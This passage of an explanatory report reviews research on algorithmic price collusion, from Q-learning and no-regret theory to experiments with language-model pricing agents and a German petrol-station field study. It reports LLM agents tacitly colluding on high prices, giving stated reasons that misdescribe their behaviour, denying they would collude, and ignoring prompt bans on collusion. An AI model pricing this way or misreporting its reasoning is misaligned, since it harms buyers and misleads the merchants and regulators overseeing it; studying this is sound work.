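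Q-learning also does badly against other algorithms. Den Boer and colleagues paired it with a version of Exp3, a method without memory that charges a price more often the more that price has earned. The table gives A's and B's profit index at a discount factor of 0.9999. Here the index measures discounted profit from the first round on, not profit after the algorithms have settled.

| | B uses Q-learning | B uses Exp3 |
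|---|---|---|
| **A uses Q-learning** | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.26, 0.62 |
| **A uses Exp3** | 0.62, 0.26 | 0.37, 0.37 |

The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner does better with Exp3 whatever the other uses, but both would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learners collude only if competitors adopt the same algorithm with the same settings at the same time, which "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement." This is a strong argument against the practical importance of the standard experiment, but a weaker argument that agents cannot learn to retaliate, since 41% of the simulated pairs learned to.

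### High prices through commitment

A seller that deploys a pricing algorithm commits, at least for a while, to a particular way of responding to the market. Its rival can then optimise against that algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this can keep prices high even if the algorithm is respectable and the rival's pricing contains no threat.

Their theorem uses the concept of regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned with the best single fixed price in hindsight. If seller $i$ charged $p_{i,t}$ in round $t$ and its rival charged $p_{j,t}$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

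$$R_T = \max_{p} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(p, p_{j,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(p_{i,t}, p_{j,t})$$

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does. Many standard methods have this guarantee, and they don't require planning ahead or any information about the rival's intentions.

In the main model, two sellers with no production costs offer the same product, and the customer always buys from the cheaper seller. Prices run from just above 0 to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller, the learner, runs a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, can use any strategy that earns it at least as much as pricing at random would.

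Suppose the optimiser really does price at random, drawing a new price between 0 and 1 in every round and never reacting to the learner. The consequences are easiest to calculate with continuous prices (own arithmetic):

1. If the learner charges $p$, it makes the sale whenever the optimiser's price is higher, which happens with probability $1-p$. It earns $p(1-p)$ on average, which is largest at a price of 1/2.
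2. Since the learner has no regret in the long run, it must charge about 1/2 in almost every round.
3. The optimiser makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 1/2. It earns 1/8 per round on average and the learner earns 1/4, so the customer pays 3/8 on average.

Random pricing therefore earns the optimiser far more than competition would, and a better strategy earns it at least as much. Because the customer's payment equals the two sellers' combined profit, the lower bound on the average price is also at least as high under a better strategy.

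The learner benefits too. If the optimiser earns $c$ per round on average, it charged at least $c/2$ in at least a fraction $c/2$ of the rounds. The learner would have earned at least $c^2/8$ per round by charging $c/2$ throughout, and since it has no regret, it earns nearly that much or more. It therefore has little reason to replace its algorithm.

The proofs guarantee the optimiser only about 1% of the monopoly price per round, and the learner much less. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically, for grids of up to 200 prices, that the customer pays about 74% of the monopoly price under the best fixed distribution of prices.

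With continuous prices, one can derive this figure directly. Let the optimiser charge more than $p$ with probability $v/p$, for prices between $v$ and 1. The learner then earns $v$ at any price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the distribution is enough to make it choose a price just below 1. The optimiser undercuts it in most rounds and earns

$$\int_v^1 p \cdot \frac{v}{p^2}\, dp = v \ln\frac{1}{v}$$

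This is largest at $v = 1/e$, where each seller earns $1/e$, or about 0.37, and the customer pays $2/e$, or about 0.74.

When the learner charges almost 1, the optimiser could earn almost 1 in the next round by charging slightly less. If it did this regularly, the learner would lower its price and both would earn less. The learner's adaptation therefore discourages undercutting much as a punishment would, although its designer meant it only to respond well to the market. Whether this arrangement involves a threat depends on whether ordinary adaptation counts as one.

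The result also assumes that there are only two sellers, that total demand is fixed, and that both sellers care about profit over a very long period. Each seller must observe the probabilities with which the other chose its prices, and the learner must be able to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the proof to a form of logit demand, if customers are sensitive enough to price.

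### When one seller reprices faster

This effect cannot occur in the two-price market, because the low price is the learner's best choice whatever the optimiser does. It does occur in the standard market with all prices, even if A commits to a single price. If A charges 1.64 in every round, B's best reply is about 1.545, which a no-regret algorithm will find. A then earns 0.237 and B 0.295, compared with 0.223 each under competition, for a profit index of 0.38. In any one round, A could earn 0.254 by dropping its price to about 1.50. A gains from holding its price only because B would lower its own price in response to a cut (own arithmetic).

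*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studies sellers that differ in how often they can change their prices. Suppose that A reprices once a week, while B's software reprices every hour. B can respond to A's price almost at once, but A must keep its price for the rest of the week. A therefore sets its price knowing that B will respond, as in the situation just described. A charges 1.64, B charges slightly less, and both earn more than if they had set their prices at the same time.

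B gives its best reply to the price it sees. Neither seller punishes the other, and no learning error is involved. The faster seller, B, gains more, but A may have no reason to catch up, because its profit would fall from 0.237 to 0.223 if it bought the same software and the two returned to setting prices simultaneously. *Learning to Charge More* points out that Brown and MacKay's results do not address reinforcement learning, so they concern the effects of pricing rules that firms choose rather than rules that agents discover.

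### Learning rules that stay competitive

Prices can be high even when both sellers run no-regret algorithms. Suppose the two sellers in the identical-product market follow the same list of random prices, drawn from the distribution above with $v = 1/e$. They always charge the same price, split the market and earn about 0.37 each. Neither would have earned more by charging any single fixed price instead, so neither has any regret (own derivation). Nisan and Zerah prove that no-regret agents can also reach arbitrarily high prices under logit demand when customers cannot decline to buy.

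A stricter standard rules this out. Swap regret is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best substitute for that price:

$$S_T = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(\phi(p_{i,t}), p_{j,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(p_{i,t}, p_{j,t})$$

where $\phi$ assigns a substitute to every price. In the shared-list example, a seller could have replaced each price with one slightly below it and won the whole market every time. Its swap regret is therefore about 0.37 per round, although its ordinary regret is zero. Chassang and Ortner (2023) and Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) showed that if both sellers' swap regret vanishes, the average price converges to the competitive price. Regulators could use this result to audit pricing algorithms.

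Many common algorithms lack this stronger guarantee but still compete. A mean-based algorithm rarely charges a price whose average performance so far has been clearly worse than another's. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two mean-based no-regret algorithms end up at competitive prices in the identical-product market. The highest price does badly against any mix of the rival's prices, so both sellers abandon it. The next highest price then does badly for the same reason, and so on down the list. However, their bound on the time this takes includes a factor of about $10^{78}$ for 20 prices.

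In the logit market, Nisan and Zerah's theorem covers a wider group, algorithms that avoid consistently inferior prices. This group includes mean-based algorithms, algorithms with vanishing swap regret and some that are neither, such as multiplicative weights with a declining learning rate.

The argument again rules out prices one after another. In the standard market, no price goes above 1.97. Whatever price its rival charges within that limit, a seller earns more at 1.68 than at any higher price, so both sellers learn to stay at or below 1.68. Once they do, a seller earns more at 1.56 than at any higher price. The ceiling then falls to 1.51, 1.49 and on towards 1.47, while a similar process rules out prices that are too low (own arithmetic).

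Nisan and Zerah simulated the logit market and found that two standard no-regret methods, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, converged to the competitive price. Q-learning, which also takes future profits into account, did not. Convergence can be slow in practice as well as in theory. In den Boer and colleagues' experiment, the two Exp3 sellers still had a profit index of 0.37 at a discount factor of 0.9999, which means that about the first 84,500 rounds matter to the seller. Some of that 0.37 comes from early random pricing on a grid of mostly high prices.

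These guarantees apply only if both sellers use such an algorithm. If one seller's algorithm has vanishing swap regret and the other seller commits to a fixed distribution of prices, the customer may pay 74% of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, with the right distribution, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. An algorithm that competes against another of the same type can therefore help to keep prices high against a different rival, so a regulator would have to examine both sellers' algorithms.

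### If buyers pay the same price

Buyers lose the same amount whether a high price rests on retaliation, a stale estimate or a commitment, but the remedies differ.

A seller could correct a learning error by adopting a better algorithm, but may see no reason to do so. When A tested the low price in the memoryless example, it gained 0.030 at once and lost 0.563 over the next four rounds. A manager looking at those five rounds would conclude that the price cut was a mistake. Synchronous learning would correct the error, but if both sellers adopted it, their customers would benefit and each seller would earn 0.223 instead of 0.337.

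When prices rise because one seller has committed to a strategy, there may be no learning error to correct. A law that banned threats in pricing algorithms would still let the optimiser use its fixed distribution and the slow seller reprice once a week. A ban on storing rivals' past prices would stop simple retaliation, but the two sellers that reached the monopoly price in round 13 had not stored any.

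## How language-model agents price against each other

Q-learners begin with no knowledge of prices and learn over hundreds of thousands of rounds. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text, so it begins with much of what people have written about pricing and competition. A firm can give it instructions in plain English and let it set prices from the first day. The objection that Q-learning is too slow therefore largely doesn't apply to language models. In most of the market types that Lee tested, the runs that settled did so within about 30 rounds, or little more than a day at one round per hour.

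### What the agent reads and writes

A language model's weights stay fixed while it sets prices, unlike a Q-learner's estimates, so it can use past results only if they are included in its prompt. In each round, the seller's software sends the model a prompt containing the seller's instructions, recent prices and profits, and any notes the model wrote in the previous round. The model replies with a price and new notes.

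Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used this design for two sellers in the standard test market, where OpenAI's GPT-4 set both prices. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, and kept one file of plans and one of insights. The prompt stated the unit cost but not the demand formula, and did not mention that the rival was a computer program.

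The agents could communicate only through their prices. This restriction matters because language models with other means of communication can collude explicitly, as they did in an experiment by the company Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues mention.

The agents use their notes as memory. When GPT-4 set prices without a rival, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased both note files after every round. Erasing only one file made almost no difference. The agents also knew something about demand before they had any data. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, all 40 answers were yes.

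### How wording changes prices

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. P1 also told it to avoid actions that undermine profitability. P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. The researchers ran each prompt in 21 markets of 300 rounds each and reported results from the last 50 rounds.

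Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With P2, the average price was 1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55 (this report's calculation). With P1, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. P2's reminder that lower prices sell more cannot explain the difference, since P1 agents already had that information.

Prices also stayed high when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when one seller used P1 and the other P2. In the last case the P1 agent charged more and the P2 agent earned more. Fish and colleagues then changed P2 to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only slightly, from 1.689 to 1.685, although in theory less patient sellers should find it harder to collude.

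In February 2026, they repeated the P1 experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, still far above the competitive 1.47, but the profit index was only 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 would have reached 0.89 (own arithmetic), so prices must often have differed between sellers, rounds or runs. GPT-5.2 kept prices high but profited less from them than GPT-4 had.

Wording had a similar effect in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

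Prompt wording can affect collusiveness as much as the choice of model does. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine models in two-seller markets and scored them on an index of collusiveness that, unlike the profit index, can exceed 1. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with another, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.04 and 0.91. These two models had only six runs each, and Haiku's scores varied widely. Still, a test with a single prompt could have classed Haiku as either collusive or competitive.

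### Do the agents expect price wars?

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. P1 agents wrote about 60% of the warnings.

To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round. They replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. When the inserted sentence recommended undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Both tests erased the agent's own notes, so erasing them cannot explain why the effects went in opposite directions.

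This is good evidence that a note about price wars can raise a price, but weaker evidence that such notes explain the high prices in ordinary runs, because few plans contained them and the effect was small. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits also made their plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, yet prices did not rise. Fish and colleagues speculate that talk of the future made the agents give it more weight, which offset the instruction.

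The prices show some retaliation. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With P1, a ten-cent cut by one seller was followed by a cut of about one cent by the other in the next round, and smaller cuts after that. Starting from the monopoly price, a seller would gain 0.043 from a one-round cut of ten cents and lose about 0.010 from this response (own arithmetic), so the retaliation would not deter a seller that knew about it. With P2, the response was weaker still. The agents may react more sharply to a large, sudden cut, which an average over ordinary price movements would not reveal. A forced price cut, like the one Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learners, would test this more directly.

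Lee's data also suggest that agents retaliate weakly. After round 30, agents based on Google's Gemini lowered their price in only 22% of cases where a rival had newly undercut them, and agents based on Claude in only 18%. About a third of the Gemini sellers and two fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price again. Prices in these markets seem to stay high partly through inertia. If the agents expect punishment because their training texts describe it, that expectation could keep prices high even when no rival would punish, much as the memoryless Q-learners' prices stayed high because they had not tested a price cut. Nobody has traced the expectation to particular training texts, but Fish and colleagues suggest that published research and court cases on collusion may contribute to it.

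### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

A language model's explanation of its price need not describe the computation that produced it, and can also be wrong about the market. In four of the 20 markets where Lee used only Gemini, all four sellers stayed at an opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. Each seller was earning 0.034 per round, less than half the competitive profit. Any one of them could have earned 0.543 by dropping its price to about 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 (own arithmetic).

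Half of the markets run by DeepSeek models settled near the competitive price, and half settled well above it. In their notes, the agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion, so a regulator who searched the notes for "collusion" would flag both groups of markets.

A model's answers to direct questions are no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no, which would falsely reassure a merchant who asked in good faith. *Faithful yet Collusive* also compared each model's collusiveness with how faithfully its stated reasoning matched its behaviour and found no significant link. With only nine models, the test could have missed a moderate link, but the result does not support the idea that models with more faithful explanations price more competitively.

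### Sellers with different goals and information

Most experiments give every seller the same agent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents differ. The main agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt specified a discount factor, either 0.95 for a patient agent or 0 for one that considered only the current round. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds.

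The table gives the average prices. Its last column, calculated for this report, shows the profit index that two sellers would reach if both charged the average price.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| One patient, one caring only about the current round | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
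| Both patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
| Both caring only about the current round | 1.47 | About 0% | About 0 |

Keppo and colleagues had predicted the direction of the first two effects with a model of permanent retaliation. If one seller detects a price cut only with probability $\rho$, its rival has no reason to cut as long as

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^C + \rho\,(\pi^C - \pi^N)}$$

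Two sellers free to choose any price can sustain the monopoly price only if their discount factors are at least 0.39 when a price cut is certain to be detected, 0.56 when the chance of detection is one in two, and 0.87 when it is one in ten (own arithmetic). A seller with a discount factor of 0 always cuts its price, so a patient rival cannot sustain a high price.

The theory predicts competitive prices in that case, but the sellers still captured about half of the possible gain from collusion. One-sided commitment may explain part of that gain. In a typical run with unequal information, the agent that could not see its rival's prices kept its own price at 1.60, and the other settled at 1.55. By my calculation, the most profitable reply to 1.60 is about 1.53, so the better-informed seller was doing little more than responding to a fixed price.

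The two models of different sizes took an average of 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two models of equal size, but ended at almost the same price. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader. In the run they examine, the larger model kept its price steady while the smaller one tried different prices before settling a few cents below it.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented prices from settling. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it had not. Keppo and colleagues conclude that buyers can be protected when sellers use different algorithms. But their Q-learner was poorly trained. Its chance of choosing a random price fell to 2% in about 1,000 rounds, compared with about a million in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment (own arithmetic). Trained Q-learners also lose most of their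 profits when they first meet other Q-learners, so the breakdown may be due more to unfamiliar partners than to different types of algorithm.

### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of identical, patient agents. They compared every price with the two-seller competitive price, which is too high a benchmark for larger markets. The fifth column of the table corrects for this (this report's calculation).

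| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Reported increase | Corrected increase | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

Adding competitors slowed agreement and eventually lowered prices, but by less than the reported figures indicate. Three agents charged exactly the joint monopoly price for three sellers, 2.00. With four, the increase over the competitive price was about as large as with two. The reported price for five sellers is the average of the lowest price in the last round, so the typical price was higher.

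### When a lower price means more successful collusion

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price. Unequal patience lowered the average to 2.00, and unequal information lowered it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues say these results support their finding that differences between agents weaken collusion.

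The lower prices would earn the sellers more profit. Two sellers charging 2.31 would have a profit index of only 0.14, because that is far above the monopoly price. At 2.09 the index would be 0.83, and at 2.00 it would be 0.96 (own arithmetic). The differences between agents lowered prices, which benefited buyers, but also moved the sellers closer to what a cartel would choose. The price figures for this model therefore do not show that differences weakened collusion.

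### Sellers with different models

Lee varied the model instead of the goal, using models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. He gave all sellers the same short version of P1 and the same information. The four sellers in each market either all used the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each used a different model. This gave 11 compositions, each with 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table compares the mixed markets with the average of the corresponding single-model markets.

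| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of the single-model markets | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
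| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 GPT-only markets, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and never settled, so the negative index for GPT does not mean that its sellers competed. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices. Buyers in these markets did slightly worse than they would have under a cartel.

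Over all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of mixing seems to depend on which models are involved. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and prices then fell for a while before largely levelling off. Lee argues that Gemini's high opening price makes the market settle at a higher price, whereas a market with Claude but not Gemini starts lower and the other models pull the price down further. The evidence for these separate effects is limited, because no permutation test for an individual mixed market remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The decline with all four models is the best supported, as it appeared in both batches of runs and remained significant after the same correction in another test.

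The sellers that raised prices did not gain the most. In markets with two models, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, which gave each DeepSeek seller an advantage worth 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Price-leadership theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern did not hold completely in the market with all four models, where Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

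These results are weak evidence about the strongest models available, because Lee used each provider's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Larger GPT-5 models may not drift aimlessly as GPT-5-nano did, since the full GPT-5 scored 0.66 and 0.46 for collusiveness in *Faithful yet Collusive*. Lee also calls the tendency to collude a property of the model, but his Claude agents used Haiku 4.5, the model whose score fell almost to zero under a different prompt. Because he used only one prompt, his experiment cannot separate a model's general tendency to collude from its reaction to that prompt's wording.

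### Which differences disrupt high prices

Keppo and colleagues find that differences between sellers weaken collusion, while Lee finds no general effect of mixing models. The results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. An agent told to ignore the future has no reason to forgo a profitable price cut, and an agent that cannot see its rival's prices cannot respond when the rival cuts them. Lee's sellers faced neither obstacle because they all had the same long-run goal and saw every price. When Keppo and colleagues also kept goals and information the same and varied only model size, prices stayed high.

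The papers also seem to conflict partly because they use different measures. Keppo and colleagues report prices, while Lee reports mainly profits. If sellers start above the monopoly price, as GPT-5-mini and many of Lee's agents did, lowering prices can raise profits. The experiments also use different models and numbers of sellers. Together, the papers suggest that a regulator would probably learn more from the instructions and data each seller's agent receives than from who supplies it. This remains an inference because no experiment has yet varied both in the same market.

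### Two sellers with one model

If competing sellers use the same language model, it may link their prices without either seller responding to the other. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this possibility mathematically. In the analysis, the language model has a propensity to recommend high prices and an output fidelity, which measures how closely its recommendations follow that propensity. The provider retrains the model from time to time, which changes the propensity.

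Cao and Hu find that prices always become competitive in the long run if fidelity is below a critical level. Above that level, either competitive or collusive prices can last, depending on the model's initial preference. With perfect fidelity, the sellers end up colluding fully unless the model starts with no tendency towards high prices.

A simpler version, set in the two-price market, shows how this can happen (the construction and arithmetic are this report's own). In each round, the shared model leans towards either the high or the low price, and each seller's recommendation follows this lean with a probability equal to the fidelity. Retraining makes the model lean high more often if high recommendations earned more on average than low ones, and less often if they earned less.

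- At 50% fidelity, the two recommendations are unrelated. The low price earns more whatever the rival charges, so retraining leads to low prices.
- At 100% fidelity, both sellers always charge the same price. High recommendations earn 0.337 and low ones 0.223, so retraining leads to high prices.
- At 90% fidelity, the starting point matters. If the model initially leans high in fewer than about 13% of rounds, retraining leads to low prices. Otherwise it ends up leaning high in about 95% of rounds.

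The critical fidelity in this example is about 80%. Above that level, recommending the high price can look profitable in the training data because the rival has usually received the same advice. A seller would still earn more by ignoring the advice and charging the low price (0.368 instead of 0.337). The high prices therefore result from misreading correlated data and do not require retaliation.

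At 90% fidelity, the sellers in the example still receive a low recommendation about one time in seven. Cao and Hu find such occasional low prices in their model and note that these give the sellers plausible deniability. They also find that infrequent retraining makes collusion more likely to last once the model has started on the collusive side, because a larger batch of data averages out chance events that could tip the model towards competition. The range of starting points for which chance determines the outcome shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it.

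Fish and colleagues ruled out coordination through retraining in their experiment, because the providers did not train on the agents' prompts. But sellers that share a model can coordinate even without retraining. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, so sellers with the same model began at a common price without searching for it. Collusion does not require a shared model, however, since Gemini and Claude sellers together reached the highest profit index of any composition.

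### Telling agents not to collude

Sellers or regulators could instruct agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is contradictory. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction for GPT-5-mini, prices with two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive price. Each seller was left with about a tenth of its competitive profit (own arithmetic), so few firms would choose such an instruction voluntarily. The result is also better evidence about how literally the model follows prompts than about competition, since agents told to care only about the current round priced just as low without the ban.

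Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Institutional AI* that banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it. They used a market in which two firms choose how much to produce of two goods, and each firm has a cost advantage in one of them. Lin and co-authors had earlier found that language models divided this market, with each firm withdrawing from the good its rival could make more cheaply.

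Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested pairs of agents from OpenAI, xAI and Google under three sets of rules, with 90 runs per set. The first had no restrictions, the second told the agents in the prompt not to collude, and the third added an outside system that enforced published rules during the competition and kept a log that nobody could alter. Only the outside system reduced collusion. As in Lee's pooled comparison, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

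Both experiments used GPT-5-mini, so the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The type of market may matter more. An agent that sets prices can obey a ban by lowering its price. When firms divide a market, each one concentrates on what it produces most cheaply, which can look like good management. An agent could therefore do this without recognising that the prompt prohibits it. An outside system can act on the resulting market shares regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions.

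## What prices in real markets show

In a simulation, researchers choose the algorithms, know the competitive price and can force one seller to cut its price to see how the other reacts. In a real market, they usually see only prices, and sellers rarely announce what software they use. Researchers therefore spend much of a field study working out who adopted an algorithm and when.

### Why a price rise is hard to attribute

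Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list obstacles to inferring collusion from market prices. Outsiders seldom know which firms have adopted pricing software. Firms that adopt it may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their prices. Even if the software raised margins, it may have done so without collusion, for example by helping firms charge more to customers who are willing to pay more.

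The last problem matters most here. Suppose two sellers in the standard test market have been charging 1.41 by mistake, and each buys software that finds the competitive price of 1.473. Their margins rise by 15% (own arithmetic), although they now compete exactly as the one-round theory predicts. A researcher could detect this with the profit index, but calculating it requires the competitive and monopoly prices, which in a real market the researcher has to estimate from a model of demand.

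Selection can bias the results in either direction. If a petrol station buys software because a new competitor has reduced its margins, a simple comparison will make the software look bad for profits. If ambitious managers buy software and also run their stations better in other ways, the profits from their better management will appear to come from the software.

Prices alone don't rule out an explicit agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. An economist who saw only their prices might have taken this for tacit collusion.

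### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the best-known field study, examines German petrol stations. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also gives a station's pricing software access to every rival's price almost immediately. According to trade publications, pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

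Nobody published a list of the stations that bought the pricing software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. According to Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, the team measured how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to changes in the crude oil price, and how strongly it responded to changes in the local weather. For each measure, they looked for the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four measures had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other.

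About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks occurred in the summer of 2017, when the software came onto the market. Every series has some week at which a break fits best, so two of these weeks can coincide by chance, but chance matches would be spread over many dates rather than concentrated in one summer.

To deal with selection, Assad and colleagues used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts but has no other connection with its margins. Most German stations belong to a brand, and a brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology or train its stations to use it. The instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. With just two groups of brands, the calculation would be

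$$\text{effect of adoption} = \frac{\text{difference in margin growth between the groups}}{\text{difference in adoption rates between the groups}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of stations adopt the software in brands that promote it and 10% do in other brands, and that margins grow by half a cent more in the first group. The extra 50 percentage points of adoption then account for that half cent, so adoption raises a station's margin by one cent.

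This works only if headquarters didn't also change something else that affects margins, such as the brand's general pricing policy. The estimate will also be too large if the break test mislabels some stations at random, because that shrinks the measured difference in adoption rates but not the difference in margins. In their 2021 working version, Assad and colleagues also used local broadband quality as an instrument, because cloud-based software needs a fast connection. The results were similar and somewhat larger, which makes a brand-wide policy change a less likely explanation.

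### Margins rose only where every station adopted

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted version of Assad and colleagues' paper. According to the published abstract, margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The increase was almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted.

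The 2021 version estimated an average effect of 9%, using three measures of pricing behaviour instead of four. For markets with two adopters, it estimated an effect of 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre. Average prices in these markets rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 per 50-litre tank. The average effect depended heavily on how the researchers identified adopters, but the effect of adoption by every competitor hardly changed between versions.

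The comparison with local monopolies tests whether the software could have raised margins without collusion, simply by predicting demand or wholesale costs better. If so, stations without competitors should benefit too. In the working version, these stations' average margins did not change significantly, and the highest prices they charged fell. The test is less informative about improvements that only matter when there is a rival, such as better tracking of the prices across the street.

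Duopolies in which only one station adopted algorithmic pricing help test those explanations. Their average margins did not change in the working-paper version, so one station's better information about its rival was apparently not enough to raise them. This result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest account based on unequal repricing speed. In the earlier example of a slow seller and a fast one, the average margin is 25% above the competitive level, but the gain disappears if both reprice equally fast (own arithmetic). The German stations showed the opposite pattern, with no gain from one adopter and a large gain from two.

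The timing suggests that the algorithms learned to raise margins. In the working version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, and Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned tacitly collusive strategies during that year. If each round lasts an hour, a year contains 8,760 rounds, about 1% of what the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues needed on average to settle. Commercial software would therefore have to learn much faster, although developers say they give it a head start by training it on past prices and sales. The delay could also have other causes. For example, managers may override a new program until they trust it, or the developer may improve the program in a later update.

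After both stations in a market had adopted the software, each also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with a cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive of the two became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Undercutting gains a station almost nothing if its rival matches every cut within minutes. If the software only let stations make their best response faster, they would be expected to follow increases as well as cuts, so the asymmetry looks more like retaliation.

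But a programmer can write a rule that matches price cuts in one line of code, and Shell had already introduced a price-matching policy in this market in 2015. The price data don't show whether the software learned a matching rule or its developer wrote one. The result also fits the learning errors described earlier, which can require two learning programs that distort each other's estimates. The study therefore gives good evidence that adoption by all local competitors softened competition, but much weaker evidence of how it did so.

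It is also unclear how independent the agents were. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one developer, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, so two competing stations may have run the same program, perhaps using data from both. Clark and Ershov do not observe which algorithm a station uses, and they recommend that competition authorities take a census. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

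### Price wars and resets on Amazon

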